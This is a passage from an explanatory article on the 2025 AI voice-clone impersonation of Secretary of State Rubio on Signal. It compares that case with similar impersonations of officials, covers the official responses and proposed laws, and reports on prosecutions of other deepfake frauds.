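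The text message fits the pattern well. The FBI printed a sample text that proposes a Signal call and gives a Signal number. The voicemails fit less well because they arrived on Signal, so the impostor either skipped the usual opening text or sent one that nobody has reported. There is no evidence about the later stages, which the impostor may never have reached.

None of this shows that the same people were responsible. The FBI described these methods in May as common criminal tactics, and it did not say in either warning how many individuals or groups were involved. After May, anyone could have copied the method from the warning. The December description covers impersonations of cabinet officials, so it may be partly based on the Rubio case. That would make some resemblance inevitable.

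The longer timeline makes Rubio's recollection of fake texts in January 2025 easier to believe. By the FBI's original dates, those texts would have come more than two months before the campaign began.

The FBI gave no count of these impersonations. Its *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) covers a much larger category of fraud and reports nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses between January 2025 and July 2026. In most of those cases a caller threatened someone with arrest unless they paid, so the figures are little help in estimating how often anyone poses as a cabinet secretary. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the bureau also warned of scammers who cloned candidates' voices before the midterm elections.

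### Susie Wiles

The closest parallel to the Rubio case became public two weeks before the Rubio impostor opened the Signal account. On 29 May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that senators, governors and business executives had received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles had told associates that someone had hacked the contacts in her personal phone, though the messages came from a different number.

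Some people who took the calls heard a voice that sounded like Susie Wiles's. The Wall Street Journal used cautious wording about AI, but Fox News cited a firmer statement from the same article, that government officials believed the impostor had used AI. As in the Rubio case, no recording or analysis is public.

Some recipients at first thought the texts were official White House requests. One legislator was asked for a list of people whom Trump might pardon, a plausible request from a chief of staff. Others became suspicious when "Wiles" asked questions about the president that she should have been able to answer. In one case the impostor asked for a cash transfer. Recipients also noticed broken grammar and a tone too formal for Wiles.

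As expected from the listening experiments, recipients described clues in what the impostor wrote and asked for, not flaws in the voice. A short voicemail from "Rubio" would have offered few clues of this kind.

A White House official confirmed an investigation on 30 May, according to the AP report in SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone", but it was unclear how anyone got into it. FBI officials told the White House that they did not think another country was involved, according to Fox News's summary of the Journal. No comparable assessment of the Rubio case is public. The Wiles case suggests that Rubio's impostor could have found the ministers' numbers in stolen contacts, but there is no report that anyone had stolen Rubio's.

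### A prime minister replies

In the summer of 2026, someone again impersonated Wiles, this time to contact Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister on 20 July. Burnham exchanged a few texts with the impostor, grew suspicious and reported them. The British embassy in Washington then alerted the White House, according to NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*. A White House official said the incident was unrelated to the hacking of Wiles's devices.

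Burnham said on 18 August that there had been "a minimal exchange of information of zero consequence". Sam Blewett of Politico, which broke the story, told NPR that he could not confirm this because nobody had produced the messages, but he said in New England Public Media's *British Prime Minister targeted by texting scam* (2026) that the two had never spoken. James MacCleary, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to investigate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists ‘zero consequence’ from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026).

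The case helps in judging the anonymous assurance that the Rubio hoaxes were unsuccessful. Burnham answered, then presented the exchange as harmless. A foreign minister could have done the same in June 2025, and an American official might still have called the attempt a failure. Unlike in the Rubio case, journalists knew whom to ask about the Burnham exchange.

Blewett also found the British defence secretary's mobile number on a website in about 20 seconds, so someone trying to reach ministers on Signal might not have needed to hack anything.

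Impostors had fooled British ministers before. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026) reports that David Cameron, as foreign secretary in 2024, had a video call with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, spent 18 minutes on the phone with a man he took for the prime minister of Armenia. That was years before anyone could buy a convincing voice clone for a few dollars, and Johnson may not have known what the Armenian prime minister sounded like.

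### Fakes for the public, and one for a senator

Coverage of the Rubio affair also mentions two other deepfakes that had a different purpose. One, from spring 2025, was a video of Rubio and Starlink, which Ukraine's government later rebutted, according to the AP report in Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*. The other, from May 2024, appeared to show Matthew Miller, then the State Department's spokesman, suggesting that Russian cities were legitimate targets for Ukraine's military. The New York Times wrote that that deepfake's makers seemed to want to stir up confusion and hostility towards the United States.

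Both videos circulated in public, where governments could see and deny them. The June 2025 messages went privately to a handful of people, so the State Department could refute them only if a recipient reported them.

The fake video call to Senator Ben Cardin in September 2024 was more like the Rubio case, but technically more ambitious because it imitated a face as well as a voice. Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke to someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller began asking politically charged questions, including some about the coming US election and missile strikes inside Russia, which raised suspicion, and Cardin ended the call.

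### Russian theft of messaging accounts

Russian intelligence services have targeted officials on Signal by a different method that is easy to confuse with the Rubio impersonation. In June 2026 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, published *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications*. The report attributes a continuing campaign to officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and to others working for the Russian military services.

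These attackers use the same trick as the "Signal Support" impostors who approached German politicians. More recently they have also asked for the backup recovery key, which lets them read a victim's old messages and take over the account. In one sample message, they pose as Signal and warn the target about hackers from Iran and "post-Soviet countries". The agencies stressed that the attackers had broken into individual accounts but had not broken the app's encryption.

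Rubio's impostor opened a new account under his name, whereas the Russian operators try to take over existing accounts, so a minister who checked the number would find nothing wrong. Both methods could serve the same purpose, since the State Department thought the Rubio impostor was also trying to gain access to accounts, but that is weak evidence of a connection. The FBI and CISA did not mention the Rubio messages.

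### What the State Department did

In the cable of 3 July, the department suggested that diplomats warn outside partners about people impersonating its officials and accounts. It told its own staff to report attempts to the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, its law enforcement and security arm. Officials from outside the department were to notify the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, a website where the public can report online fraud. A foreign minister's office would probably call the American embassy instead, which is a good reason to warn the embassies.

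The department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, opened her 8 July briefing by saying that she was speaking in her own voice, "not AI". Andrea Mitchell of NBC asked how the impersonation could have happened and whether the impostor had gained any access. According to Rev's transcript, *State Department Press Briefing for 7/08/25* (2025), Bruce replied that the department was "monitoring and addressing the matter" and would give no further details for security reasons.

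Mitchell then asked whether Bruce could at least tell Americans that there had been no damage. Bruce would not say, nor would she say whether the department, another agency or an outside company had discovered the impersonation. The same day, an anonymous official told the AP that the hoaxes had failed. Bruce may just have been following the usual practice of not discussing an open investigation, but the department has never said on the record that the hoaxes failed.

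The department promised the Post a "thorough investigation" and further safeguards, as quoted in The Week's *AI scammer fakes Rubio messages to top officials*. The FBI declined to comment. Bruce had told reporters they would be the first to hear when there was something to report, but no findings have been made public.

### Krishnamoorthi's questions

On 14 July, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Rubio asking for answers by 1 August. At a hearing in March, he had asked a question through a deepfake of himself to show how easily someone could impersonate a political leader.

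The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), contains six questions. In the first, Krishnamoorthi asked for a detailed description of the incident, the content of the messages and any information about a suspect. He also asked what the department was doing to prevent further impersonations and whether it was considering technical ways to authenticate its communications.

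Two questions concerned the impersonation of foreign officials. One was whether the department had an official procedure for verifying messages from them, and the other was whether it had planned for a deepfake that set off a diplomatic incident or misled intelligence analysts. These questions matter because American diplomats are as vulnerable to impersonators as foreign ministers are. The remaining questions were about Chinese AI companies. Krishnamoorthi acknowledged that he had no information linking a foreign state to the incident and that ordinary hoaxers could have been responsible.

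As a member of the minority party, he could not compel an answer. CyberScoop and NPR covered the Rubio case again, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither mentioned a reply. This is weak evidence that the department never replied, because both were reporting on other developments and it could have answered him privately.

### Existing law and new bills

Impersonating a federal officer was already a crime, whether or not the impersonator used AI. Section 912 of the federal criminal code applies to anyone who falsely pretends to be a federal officer and either acts as one or uses the pretence to demand or obtain money, a document or something else of value. The maximum prison term is three years.

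The quoted parts of the cable don't show the impostor demanding anything of value. On that evidence, a prosecutor would probably have to argue that leaving messages as the secretary of state amounted to acting as him. The full recordings might make the case much easier.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, proposed the AI Fraud Deterrence Act on 25 November 2025. The bill would make it a crime to impersonate federal officials with AI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025). It would also raise the maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years when the offender uses AI (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive*, 2025). Wire fraud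 already carries up to 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank, so the bill might change the fines for that offence more than the sentences.

The bill would amend existing fraud statutes, according to Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*. This approach suits cases where criminals want money, and there is no evidence that Rubio's impostor did. A related Senate bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop best practices against digital impersonation fraud. The Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester lists Microsoft and AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, among the bill's supporters. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

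### No suspect named

By early December 2026, there were no reports that the authorities had publicly identified or charged anyone over the Rubio messages or the 2025 Wiles impersonation.

Investigators have had more success in cases where voice cloning was allegedly used to steal money. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took at least $129 million from companies. According to Kapko (2026), *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, someone posing as a chief executive allegedly asked an employee who could authorise large transfers for help with a confidential deal. Someone posing as a lawyer from a well-known firm then dealt with the employee and made the transaction look legitimate. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in Britain, and they are awaiting extradition, according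 to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Lawyers for one of them say he was not involved.

The same month, a Florida man received a 47-month sentence for a $260,000 cryptocurrency fraud in which he used AI to mimic a popular streamer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). A Mexican case is closer to Rubio's because the voices belonged to officials. In October 2026, authorities there arrested a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, along with relatives and a bodyguard, on suspicion of cloning the voices of judges, governors and presidential staff for extortion, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).

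All three cases involved money, and investigators can trace payments. The Rubio impostor is not known to have received any. The phone number behind the account might be a lead, but the FBI noted in May that people who send phishing texts typically use software to generate numbers that are not tied to a particular phone or subscriber. Signal could not help much either, since it has answered past subpoenas with little more than the dates an account was created and last connected.

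Still, a year and a half without an announcement doesn't mean the investigation has failed. Prosecutors say the $129 million fraud began in July 2024, and the first arrest came almost two years later. The authorities may also know who sent the Rubio messages and have reasons to keep it secret, especially if the sender worked for a foreign intelligence service.
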